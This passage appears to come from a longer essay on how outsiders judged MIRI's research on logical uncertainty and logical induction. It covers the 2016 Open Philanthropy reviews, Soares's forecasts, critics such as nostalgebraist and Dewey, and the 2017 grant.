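The reviews of the third paper show most clearly what outsiders could check. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) considers a program that predicts the results of longer and longer computations and has to wait longer and longer to learn whether it was right. The program can consult a pool of forecasters and must learn which of them to follow. Researchers usually measure success by *regret*, the program's total loss minus the total loss of whichever forecaster did best.

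Long delays can make regret misleading. Suppose everyone must predict a fair coin once before seeing it, then a second coin ten times before seeing it, then a third a hundred times, and so on. The best prediction is always 50 percent, which loses 1/4 each time under squared error. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty loses 0 on each prediction when the coin shows heads and 1 when it shows tails. After three coins and 111 predictions, a forecaster who always predicts 50 percent has lost 27.75. If the third coin shows heads, the gambler has lost at most 11, all from the first two coins. If it shows tails, the same is true of a gambler who always predicts tails. After each coin is revealed, one of the two gamblers has a better record than the forecaster, even though the forecaster was right about the odds.

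The paper's algorithm, EvOp, avoids this by comparing two forecasters only on predictions made after the answer to the previous test prediction was known, so a hundred guesses about the same coin count once. If the pool contains a forecaster who makes the best possible predictions for some sequence of computations, EvOp eventually predicts that sequence equally well. The authors describe their bounds on how long this takes as "very, very weak".

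An external reviewer asked why the paper had not simply used a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the coin example was meant to show how that method fails, since by the end of each run it gives the most weight to whichever gambler has been lucky. Soares was an insider telling a critic that he had missed something, but anyone who knows the method can confirm the point by working through the example.

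The other external reviewer doubted the example itself, believing that its sensible forecaster has vanishing regret on the usual definition. The sensible forecaster does beat each gambler when losses are averaged over the possible results of the coins, with a loss of 27.75 against 55.5 after three coins. But Garrabrant and colleagues compare him with whichever gambler did best after the coins have landed, and on that definition his regret stays large. A referee can explain this dispute but can't settle it by checking the algebra, because both calculations are right and the disagreement is about which definition suits the problem.

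Outsiders also judged the difficulty of the work well. One external reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write up a correct proof in another month or two. The other thought any competent graduate student would need "a day or two". Their estimates differed widely, but both considered the result easy, and Soares wrote later that year that MIRI had finished the proof in less than a week.

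The first reviewer also found gaps in the proof. To compare two forecasters, EvOp builds a list of test predictions, and the proof works only if the expected outcome of the next test depends only on what has happened so far. But the length of the list depends on later observations. Some quantities in the proof seemed to the reviewer to depend on this length, so knowing them could reveal something about the future, and the averaging step might fail. The proof also treated a random quantity as a fixed number. The reviewer concluded that "the validity of the results cannot be established", although the proof could probably be fixed with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, a co-author, posted clarifications to show that the quantities depended only on earlier observations, and MIRI updated the paper.

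The main theorem still seems to hold after the repair. Even so, an outsider to MIRI's program found a weakness in the proof that three insiders had left in, and did not need to share their motives to find it.

### Soares's forecasts and the reviews

The table compares Soares's forecasts for external reviewers with the results. The reviews of Kosoy's draft are not public.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Result |
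|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem-proving software | 25% | 65% | 10% | One review, favorable |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One critical, one lukewarm |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two critical reviews |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | "Very mixed" reviews overall |

MIRI (2016) said the reviews were generally negative and mostly matched these predictions, which it described as low-confidence. Some of the detailed matches were impressive. Soares had expected reviewers to ask why the paper on delays did not use the usual simplifications, and an external reviewer and an advisor both asked this. He had also expected people to find *Inductive Coherence* correct but its purpose unclear.

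Soares was wrong about the theorem-proving paper, which the reviewers liked best. He expected most readers not to understand it and a few to dismiss it as an attempt at something Gödel had shown to be impossible, but the external reviewer explained precisely why Gödel's theorem did not rule it out. His remark about serious technical flaws also held up poorly. Nobody had called the paper's theorem false, but the reviewer had found "important problems" in the proof of one of its main ingredients.

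One can score Soares's forecasts by sorting the five published external reviews into his categories. If the theorem-proving review counts as "good", both reviews of *Inductive Coherence* as "meh", and both of *Asymptotic Convergence* as "bad", his forecasts gave this combination a probability of 0.10 × 0.60² × 0.35², or about 0.0044. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave each category one chance in three would have assigned it (1/3)^5, or about 0.0041. Soares gave the results of the four logical uncertainty reviews about 3.6 times the probability that this forecaster would have, but his forecast for the theorem-proving paper erased nearly all of that advantage. If the more critical review of *Inductive Coherence* counts as "bad", he does worse than chance. Five reviews are far too few to say how well he understood outsiders, but they don't support the idea that MIRI could generally foresee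 their reactions.

### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy described the work as technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the theorem-proving paper as a notable exception. Its advisors compared everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in the same time.

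The advisors generally didn't believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing AI risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's potential particularly tentative and reported that some advisors saw significant value in versions of the agenda.

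Soares agreed with the advisors that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He was more pessimistic than they were about making such systems safe without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. One advisor said he would rather see research like a recent variant of Q-learning. Q-learning, a popular method of reinforcement learning, tends to overestimate how good a situation is, and the variant corrects this error. Soares agreed that this was a good place to focus effort, but he expected the wider field to do such work without MIRI's help. The reviewers could not have settled any of these disagreements by checking the papers.

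He also conceded that choosing which problems to pursue was "very much a question of mathematical intuition", and that he had found it very difficult to convey the reasoning behind such intuitions. He hoped these intuitions would become easier to judge as MIRI built a record of solving its problems or failing to. Goldman thought novices should look for this kind of evidence, but it was not available in 2016.

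Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. It had considered and decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. MIRI was then spending somewhat less than $2 million a year, and the grant was the largest it had ever received. Few of the reasons for the grant had much to do with the reviewed papers. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with an early and detailed description of the problem of giving AI the right values, wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, and hoped for better results from a new agenda on machine learning. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

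Open Philanthropy also supported MIRI because it was uncertain about its own review. If MIRI's research was better than it looked, supporting it could be very valuable, especially because traditional funders were unlikely to do so. But Open Philanthropy said it would probably stop renewing its support after two or three years if it did not see a stronger case for the research.

### What an unimpressed reviewer can show

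According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI had warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews are weak evidence about its progress.

Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that MIRI has made substantial progress, and that reviewers are unimpressed 80 percent of the time if it has and 90 percent of the time if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio of an unimpressed review is then 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89. Your odds go from 1:1 to 0.89:1, and your probability of progress falls from 50 percent to 47. If reviewers were unimpressed only 30 percent of the time when MIRI had made substantial progress, the ratio would be 1/3 and your probability would fall to 25 percent.

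More reviewers help only if they make their mistakes independently. Under the first set of numbers, five independent reviewers who were all unimpressed would lower your estimate to about 36 percent. But MIRI attributed a poor review to the reviewers' lack of context, and they would all have lacked much the same context, so each further poor review would add little evidence.

If MIRI's warning was right, nobody should conclude from lukewarm reviews alone that it was making no progress. This is a valid defense, and a stronger one than if MIRI had offered it after seeing the results. But it gives no one a reason to believe that MIRI was making progress. A donor who thought progress was 50 percent likely before the reviews would think it 47 percent likely afterwards, and one who started at 10 percent would end at 9. Donors keep roughly the opinions they started with, which are what MIRI and its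 critics were arguing about. MIRI's research also earns no credit from the warning coming true, because a group that had made no progress could have given the same warning, and it would have come true at least as often.

Soares's probabilities give only half of what is needed to use the review as a test of the work's value. He believed that MIRI was making progress, so his 8 percent for a good external review of *Asymptotic Convergence* is roughly what he expected if the work was valuable. The other half is the probability that worthless work would get a good review, which Beckstead didn't ask for. Had he asked for both, the two sides could have looked in advance for questions whose answers would differ depending on whether the work was valuable.

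The theorem-proving paper suggests that such questions exist. Its external reviewer had the right background in a neighboring field and recognized the achievement without a long discussion with MIRI. This makes it harder to say that nothing MIRI does is likely to impress reviewers. But that praise carries little weight under Yudkowsky's theory, because he thought the benefit to the world would come from simple ideas, not difficult proofs. If indifference to a simple idea doesn't count against MIRI and praise for a difficult proof doesn't count in its favor, no paper review of this kind could have measured the conceptual progress MIRI cared about most.

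The reviewers found the gaps in a proof, gave difficulty estimates close to MIRI's, and pointed to applications that Soares agreed were missing. Soares's published reply did not propose a different test, and Open Philanthropy said it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond what it was already doing, which included long conversations with MIRI and other safety researchers. Those conversations mattered more than the reviews for the question the reviews could not answer, because they supplied some of the context that MIRI said reviewers lacked.

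### Dewey and Christiano

Dewey had more of that context than most, because he had worked with MIRI before and had done alignment research at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In the comments on MIRI's fundraising post of October 2016, Soares wrote that he had expected a large gap with most of the advisors, because MIRI had not talked much with Olah, Amodei or Steinhardt about the reasoning behind its agenda, but that the size of the gap with Dewey surprised him. If Soares thought that someone with Dewey's background would probably follow a good case for the agenda, then Dewey not seeing one is stronger evidence than a professor's indifference to a single paper.

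Soares blamed himself. Dewey had asked him which specific failure an advanced AI would exhibit if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, when he should have said that MIRI mostly doesn't choose its problems by working back from particular failures. Midway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he had understood so far, and Soares found many places where Dewey's understanding was very different from what Soares had meant. This is better evidence of inferential distance than a bad review would be, because Soares could compare Dewey's account with what he had meant. But the account also gave Soares a chance to correct the misunderstandings, and Open Philanthropy still wrote, after "a great deal of effort", that it remained unconvinced of the research's value. Dewey gave his own reasons in an essay the following year.

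Christiano is the best evidence on the other side. Open Philanthropy observed that he had thought about the relevant topics longer than any of the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. It suggested that he might understand the problem of giving AI the right values more deeply and have a better sense of how MIRI's work could help. On this reading, outsiders can't see the value of the work until they learn more, as MIRI would predict. Christiano would then be like Nguyen's partial expert, who can recognize good work that a complete novice can't.

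The other reading is that Christiano's interest in the research explains both the time he spent on it and his support for it. People tend to spend more time on research they find promising, so the person who has thought about it longest will often be its strongest supporter, even if it leads nowhere. Christiano had also written a paper with MIRI's Fallenstein and Taylor in 2015. Open Philanthropy had steered the selection toward newer staff partly because of such ties, but it couldn't remove the effect of working on the same problems with the same people.

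Christiano's record makes the second reading less persuasive than it would be for a follower of MIRI. One of the advisors who doubted that the theorem-proving paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI cited Christiano's analysis as a reason. Someone who rejects part of a program on its merits is more likely to have judged the rest independently, so his approval carries more weight under Goldman's test. Christiano had also seen logical induction, which Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt had not, so his optimism may have come partly from better evidence and not just from longer acquaintance. But Dewey had seen it too, and he was unconvinced. Since these two well-informed experts reached different conclusions, we can't tell from the review whether understanding MIRI's research leads people to value it.

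Soares had made a more specific prediction, giving a 70 percent chance that Christiano would regard the two finished papers on logical uncertainty, taken together, as legitimate progress. Nobody published a verdict on the pair, so this prediction has not been scored.

### What Soares wished he had explained

The word "together" mattered a great deal to Soares because he considered the two papers a single result, as he mentioned at the end of his message to Beckstead. *Inductive Coherence* describes a way to respect the logical relations between claims. If two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities should add up to at most 1, even before anyone knows which is false. *Asymptotic Convergence* describes a way to respect observed patterns, such as the even spread of the digits of π, before anyone has proved them. MIRI was interested because the obvious methods for doing these two things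 did not fit together. Garrabrant and colleagues did both at once with logical induction, which they put online that September.

In the comments on MIRI's fundraising post, Soares agreed that the two papers were technically unimpressive, in the sense that their results are fairly easy to get once someone is looking for them. He said the impressive step was Garrabrant's realization that there were two separate abilities to look for and that the simple way of getting each one ruled out the other. He thought the reviewers had mostly judged how hard it was to turn these insights into theorems, because it is much harder to judge in hindsight how difficult it was to come up with an insight.

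When Soares gave low odds of a good review, he meant that the papers provided little evidence about the quality of MIRI's work. He believed Open Philanthropy had taken him to mean only that *external* reviews would provide little evidence. Open Philanthropy then gave significant weight to its own advisors' reviews of the same papers, which surprised Soares, and his surprise surprised Open Philanthropy. He called this an honest miscommunication and wrote that he should have taken more time and care to explain himself from the start.

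The advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* for Open Philanthropy had read MIRI's blog post about the two papers, and noted that MIRI was finding its two notions of good reasoning difficult to reconcile. He called this "perhaps more interesting" than the paper and could imagine it leading to something that would excite him more, though he was not very optimistic. He also thought it very possible that he had misjudged the result. An outsider could therefore find the claimed insight with the help of a blog post, but he could not tell whether it was important, and he had little to go on until logical induction was written up.

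Gregory Lewis, a skeptical commenter on the same thread, thought Soares's explanation made matters worse. Donors had long worried about the technical quality of MIRI's output, he wrote, so MIRI should have sent whatever papers would look best to academics. Soares answered that MIRI had produced only ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. He said MIRI had submitted a stronger paper, about agents who must learn to predict each other, which a leading AI conference had accepted. Soares had put its chance of a good external review at 40 percent or more, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet other criteria. Lewis did think the comparison with a graduate student was harsh, since the reviewers had seen only a selection of MIRI's work.

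Earlier in the thread, Soares had argued that some inferential distance was to be expected, because MIRI had thought about these problems for more than a decade and had ruled out many obvious approaches. Lewis didn't accept this as the main explanation. The review had involved outside experts, two people who had previously worked with MIRI, and 100 hours of Dewey's time, and Lewis struggled to imagine a fairer hearing. He thought that if even Dewey could not see the value of the work, it was more likely that MIRI was on the wrong track or was not doing much good research. Blaming a lack of understanding, he said, made MIRI sound "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". Soares called Lewis's skepticism reasonable and said that a cautious donor would be right to wait for clearer successes.

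Four days before the end of its autumn fundraiser, MIRI had raised about $384,000. Soares estimated that this was roughly 35 to 60 percent of what he would have expected based on past years. Lewis suspected that Open Philanthropy's criticism had discouraged donors. Soares worried that donors might be leaving it to Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI, or taking the grant as a signal to give less. The fundraiser ended at $589,248, short of its $750,000 target, and later donations made up the difference.

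Lewis also bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds, payable to the winner's choice of charity, that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favorable. The bet was about a funder's opinion, which is easier to settle than whether a theory will make AI safe. Lewis lost, and Shulman chose MIRI as the charity.

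## Logical induction and Open Philanthropy's second decision, 2016 to 2017

Open Philanthropy's external reviewers never saw logical induction. Outsiders could first check it in September 2016, when MIRI put a 130-page paper online. A little over a year later, one outsider's opinion of the work helped MIRI get a much larger grant.

### Prices, traders and exploitation

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Every day their reasoner posts prices between $0 and $1 for mathematical statements and must buy or sell shares at those prices. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes a growing list of theorems. In the paper's standard example, the list on day *n* contains every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner tries to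 set sensible prices long before the proofs arrive.

Its customers are *traders*, programs that read all the prices up to today's and decide how many shares of each statement to buy or sell. A trader must be efficiently computable, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also change gradually as prices change, because of statements like "My price today is below 50 cents." Shares of this statement are worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price, but one that switches gradually must pass through a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and the reasoner can post that price.

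A trader *exploits* the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a bounded loss. More exactly, the trader's holdings on day *n*, counting cash paid and received, have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to the statements that does not contradict the theorems published by then. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values, over all days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

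Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 100, the trader is never more than $50 down. By day 1,000 it is $500 up, and it keeps gaining 50 cents a day. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. For example, a trader might buy ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the theorem "A or B" then appears on the list, at least ten of the shares must be worth $1 each, so the trader is at least $5 ahead even if neither A nor B has a proof. To avoid such losses, the reasoner has to keep its prices consistent with the logical relations between statements.

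A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. The paper's main theorem is that for any list of theorems a program can generate, another program can compute prices that meet this criterion. The proof uses the fact that for any single trader, there are prices at which it cannot gain by trading. The algorithm combines many traders into one large trader, adds more each day, and sets prices that leave the large trader with almost nothing to gain.

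The criterion weakens an old test of rationality. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that a bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit from anyone who breaks them. But a bookmaker who knows just one logical fact that his customer doesn't can do the same, so only someone who knew all of logic would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that the reasoner be safe from bookmakers who must compute their bets efficiently.

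### A distant digit of π

The paper's main example uses digits of π that are too far out to compute. The Ackermann function, Ack, grows so fast that Ack(3, 3) is 61 but Ack(4, 4) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Let statement *n* be "The digit of π at position Ack(*n*, *n*) is a 7." Each statement is easy to write down and is either provable or refutable, but the reasoner cannot calculate the digit on day *n*.

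Suppose the reasoner settles on a price of 15 cents for these statements. A trader can then sell one share of each. About one statement in ten turns out to be true, so the trader takes in 15 cents a share and pays out 10 cents on average. After 1,000 settled bets, it is about $50 ahead. If it limits how many bets it has open at once, it can continue forever while risking only a fixed sum, so it exploits the market. At 6 cents, a trader could do the same by buying. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach 10 cents and stay near it until the theorem list settles the digit. This assumes that no efficient program can predict these digits, which nobody has proved. If a trader could profit from a pattern in them, the inductor would have to learn that pattern too.

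This answers the problem about the 87,653rd digit, where the ordinary laws of probability allow only a probability of 0 or 1. A logical inductor can give a claim about an uncomputed digit a probability of ten percent today and still obey those laws in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every price converges, because a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, every theorem has a probability of 1, and if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A.

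They also prove that the inductor learns patterns faster than it can verify them. One example is a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general, and whose running time grows rapidly from one input to the next. The only way to prove the claim for a particular input is to run the program. A trader could buy one share whenever today's statement about the program costs less than 95 cents, wait for the proof, collect a dollar and start again. It would earn at least 5 cents each time on a stake of less than a dollar. If the price fell below 95 cents infinitely often, the trader would gain without limit, which a logical inductor rules out. The price can therefore fall below 95 cents only finitely often, and the same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below a dollar. From some day on, the inductor is nearly certain of each new statement well before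 anyone could check it.

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind, and say that their algorithm has 12 of them. They designed it only to be computable and safe from efficient traders, and the other ten properties followed. An outsider can use this as evidence of the work's significance, because a mathematician can check that the properties follow without caring why MIRI wanted them. The researchers wrote the list themselves, but they included properties that their algorithm lacks.

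The main limitation is that the guarantees hold only in the long run. The proofs show that the prices eventually behave well, but this may take unimaginably long. The algorithm also wastes computing resources and can't direct them to the questions most worth working on. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical."

### What outsiders made of the paper

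Scott Aaronson, a prominent theoretical computer scientist, described the paper on his blog within weeks. In *Stuff That's Happened*, Aaronson (2016) called it "sophisticated" and hoped it would get the attention it deserved from mathematicians, logicians, economists and AI researchers. He had already written about the role of computational limits in questions like the paper's, and Garrabrant and colleagues credit his arguments with some of their inspiration. This background let him see what the paper was about without spending years at MIRI. He praised the paper for its work on the puzzle about mathematical probability and made no claim about AI safety.

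The physicist Matt Leifer replied in the comments that the paper solved a "pseudo problem." In his view, the bookmaker argument forbids only bets that a person *believes* will certainly lose. A mathematician who bets against a conjecture that is later proved has not been irrational, so nobody needs a theory to excuse the bet. Another commenter, Corey, answered that people who want to prove AI systems safe need probabilities for statements in formal systems, but Leifer's approach attaches probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Leifer evidently understood the project but held a different view of what probability is, and more familiarity with MIRI's work would not necessarily have changed it.

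Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also presented the criterion in a 15-page version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, published in the proceedings of TARK, an academic conference on rationality and knowledge. This gave the work an ordinary academic credential, though conference referees do not usually check every step of a 130-page argument.

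The blogger nostalgebraist wrote the most detailed criticism, which a reader linked to on a forum for agent foundations research under the title *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*. He thought the central definition was too weak to identify good reasoning, though he did not dispute the theorems. Posting on the forum as IAFF User 240, he explained that the definition depends on whether a trader can make an infinite profit, but not on how quickly the inductor closes the gap the trader is exploiting.

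His best example is a change to how the algorithm adds traders to its mixture. Suppose it stopped adding them after some number far too large to reach in a human lifetime. In nostalgebraist's view, this would ruin the paper's guarantees, but nobody alive would ever see a different price. The guarantees therefore don't show whether the prices we would see are any good. He compared this to solving an equation by trying every fraction in an arbitrary order. That method eventually gets as close as you like to the answer, but it is useless, and a proof that it converges doesn't distinguish it from a good method.

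Another commenter, Alex, pointed out that no program can even compute how long to run the algorithm before its price for a given statement is close to the final one. If one could, you could run the algorithm for that long on each statement, and every theorem would be priced above 50 cents and every refutable statement below. Logicians have long known that no program can separate theorems from refutable statements.

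Vadim Kosoy, whose draft had been among the five results in the 2016 review, defended the paper. Kosoy wrote that half of theoretical computer science consists of long-run results and that the algorithm was never supposed to be practical. It proves that the criterion can be met at all, which wasn't obvious, and more efficient versions might follow for particular kinds of problem. Another defender argued that nostalgebraist was asking for too much. There can't be a date after which every trader has stopped winning, because a trader can have hard facts built into it that the reasoner won't discover until later. It is possible to limit how much each trader ever wins, and the paper's algorithm does this, though the authors had not made it explicit. The same defender used logical induction in other research but thought any practical algorithm was unlikely to look much like it.

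Nostalgebraist found a weakness in the link between the theorems and the idea of good reasoning. The insiders answered with mathematics, and nobody told him that he had to spend years on the subject before he could judge it. By the end, he accepted that the construction might inspire practical methods but doubted that the criterion would explain why they worked. The two sides still disagreed about the result's significance, but they could say precisely where they disagreed because MIRI had written the result down in full.

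### Dewey's essay and Soares's reply

This discussion did not settle whether logical induction would help make AI safe. Daniel Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, addressed that question in a July 2017 essay on highly reliable agent design. He wrote that he had often left conversations with MIRI without clear reasons for its view. He had tried to write more detailed arguments for it, but they did not seem to capture what MIRI thought, so he used a simple one instead.

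The argument Dewey reconstructed starts from the premise that people may be unable to correct an AI system once it is capable enough. If its designers have no satisfying account of how such a system should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic. The safest course is therefore to understand reasoning properly first. The argument relies on the hope that basic understanding protects against problems nobody has thought of, so it doesn't depend on any particular failure. Dewey granted that basic science of this kind has an outstanding record, from Maxwell to Turing.

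He agreed with much of this, including MIRI's complaints about existing theories such as AIXI. But he doubted that the new theory would apply to the systems people would build. He knew of no one who had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system's reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but this was much less than MIRI hoped for.

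Dewey also thought the research would have won more strong supporters among AI researchers if it were very promising. MIRI could attribute the lack of support to its unusual style and distance from universities, and he accepted that these mattered. However, other ideas MIRI had promoted, such as designing AI systems that accept correction, had attracted researchers elsewhere despite the same obstacles. The 2016 reviewers had also described the papers thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately, which would be surprising if they had failed to understand them.

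Dewey then gave the best counterexample to his own argument, MIRI's work on decision theory, which asks what makes a choice rational. He was fairly sure this work was a significant step forward for philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. In this case he did blame communication and social barriers, mainly because a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work thought well of it. He had no comparable evidence for highly reliable agent design as a whole, so he did not excuse its lack of supporters in the same way.

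Finally, Dewey thought another approach looked better. Drawing on Paul Christiano's writing, he suggested training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system would not need a perfect grasp of human values to know that people object to being killed. If this worked, the theory would have little left to contribute. He gave a mature theory about a 20 percent chance of helping significantly if researchers did little other alignment work, and about a 10 percent chance once he allowed for the alternatives.

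He might have gone lower if he had relied only on his own arguments. He called the confidence of MIRI's researchers an "extremely important factor" in the theory's favor, because they were thoughtful, shared his values and had recognized the risks of AI early. He thought it would be a mistake to give them only a 1 percent chance of being closer to the truth than he was. He was giving fairly large weight to judgment he could not check, and the track record behind that judgment concerns the danger of AI rather than the mathematics.

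Dewey also said that the thing most likely to change his mind was a demonstration that someone could use a complete axiomatic description to understand or improve a real AI system. He would also be more optimistic about MIRI's approach if learning from people turned out to have serious problems. More support among AI researchers might have the same effect, but he was "frankly not sure" how many supporters it would take. The demonstration is the most useful test of the three, because outsiders could recognize a success without sharing MIRI's intuitions. If nobody attempted it, that would not count heavily against MIRI.

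Soares called Dewey's reconstruction a decent summary but corrected its emphasis. He did not think advanced AI had to be free of bugs, and he expected most serious flaws to produce a system that didn't work or was obviously unsafe. He worried about early decisions that look small and are hard to undo. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes decades later. He also gave unforeseen problems less weight than Dewey had, because MIRI often focused on kinds of failure it thought were easy to foresee.

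Soares repeated that MIRI didn't choose its problems by working back from particular failures. It studied logical uncertainty because any realistic system has to reason about facts it hasn't had time to work out, and designers will need to understand how it does this. This confused Dewey, because MIRI seemed not to be using foreseeable failures to choose this problem. Soares explained that a general picture of likely failures, such as systems that learn to mislead their programmers, guided all of MIRI's choices. He expected the theory to help with many of these failures at once "in a gestalt way," without MIRI having to match each problem to a failure. Dewey said he would think more about it.

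The explanation is coherent, and basic research often helps in this way. But it shows why the claim of relevance was hard to test. If MIRI had said that ignorance of logical uncertainty would cause a particular malfunction, people could have looked for that malfunction in existing systems. They had much less to look for when the benefit was a general improvement in understanding.

### Four arguments for one agenda

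Five years later, in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) reviewed the published and informal debate and consulted people who had taken positions in it. They found four separate arguments for the research and concluded that "existing discourse is not clear about what the disagreements are."

The most modest argument, *incidental utility*, is only that the research teaches us something useful about AI safety, which doesn't imply that other approaches are worse. The other three all include the claim that this is the most important kind of safety research and that there is no hope of aligning smarter-than-human AI without it. The *deconfusion* argument is that people first have to stop being confused about what agents and reasoning are, even if this produces no exact theory. Under *precise specification*, we need a theory exact enough to build at least one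 safe system from the ground up. Under *prediction*, we need a theory we could use to predict roughly how any advanced system will behave, including one somebody else built by methods nobody understands.

How successful logical induction looks depends on which argument it is judged by. It easily satisfies the first argument, since it taught people something about reasoning under limited resources. It is also a plausible example of deconfusion, because nobody knew before it whether a single criterion could yield so many of the desired properties. But it is a long way from a theory for building a safe system, let alone one for predicting the behavior of a neural network.

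Dewey's main objection was that complete axiomatic theories had never helped with real AI systems. This is a strong reply to someone who wants to specify or predict a system exactly, but a much weaker one to Soares if he was mainly defending deconfusion, which can succeed without a complete theory. Rice and Manheim observe that proponents have sometimes used more than one of the arguments or left it unclear which they meant. A critic may therefore refute one version without addressing the one his opponent believes. This can happen without bad faith, but it makes the overall claim very hard to refute. Outsiders could have tested MIRI's judgment more easily if MIRI had said which argument mattered most and what would count as failure.

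### Why a funder might pay for research it doubts

Dewey's 10 percent figure was compatible with giving MIRI some money. A funder can spread its money over several approaches, and the first few researchers on a neglected idea may achieve more than the hundredth on a popular one. Dewey noted that few others were likely to support this research if Open Philanthropy didn't, and that MIRI could readily use more money.

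Suppose a funder can pay 100 researchers to work on either of two approaches. It thinks the popular one has a 50 percent chance of being right and the unpopular one a 10 percent chance. Suppose also that work on the wrong approach is worthless, while the value of work on the right one grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so that four times as many produce twice as much. The funder then does best by assigning 96 researchers to the popular approach and 4 to the other. If it gave the unpopular approach a 20 percent chance, it would assign 14 researchers to it, and at 1 percent it would assign none.

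This reasoning can justify a grant without anyone agreeing that the research is good. However, it would equally justify funding a crank, whose idea is certain to be neglected. A funder needs evidence that the chance of success is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent or zero, and part of Dewey's evidence was the conviction of the people asking for money. He was enthusiastic about supporting some research of this kind, so that evidence could accumulate and other AI researchers could encounter it. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size for this purpose and was ambivalent about paying for it to expand.

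### The larger grant

Three months later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The average of $1.25 million a year was two and a half times the 2016 grant and not far below the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, according to its grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). MIRI reported that Open Philanthropy was open to giving more if other donors matched it, so that its share of MIRI's funding would not exceed half.

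On the page, Open Philanthropy gives two main reasons for increasing the grant sooner than expected. One was unrelated to MIRI's research. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, but it worried less after making several other grants in the field.

Open Philanthropy's other reason was a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher it did not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors and in the machine learning community generally. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable interest and reputation who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work.

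MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) accurately presented this as a favorable change in how the funder saw MIRI's technical output, but the change was limited. Open Philanthropy said its advisors' opinions, taken together, still left it skeptical of the value of MIRI's research. The review had made it more confident that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable," given how different the work was from other safety research. Open Philanthropy also said it would not generally give any lab a comparable grant based on one such review. The review mattered because it strengthened an existing case based on MIRI's thoughtfulness, values, distinctive perspective and history.

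This is the portfolio argument with one piece of evidence added. Open Philanthropy needed only a reason, preferably from outside MIRI, to think that MIRI had a non-negligible chance of being right.

### What one anonymous expert can establish

For decision theory, Dewey had a qualified outsider who had examined the work and admired it. The reviewer provided something close to that for highly reliable agent design, where Dewey had lacked it. This was evidence against the view that only people already committed to MIRI's program could see value in it. It also gives some support to Soares's claim that the 2016 reviewers couldn't see the main idea from two separate papers, because at least one well-regarded outsider was very impressed once MIRI published the result that combined them.

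Aaronson saw within weeks that the result was interesting, and nostalgebraist found its weak point, though neither had spent years on MIRI's problems. This also counts against the strongest version of the claim about inferential distance. Outsiders evidently had less trouble evaluating an important result when they could read a full account of it. The remaining defense is that outsiders could not see MIRI's best work until someone wrote it up, but that is true of most research.

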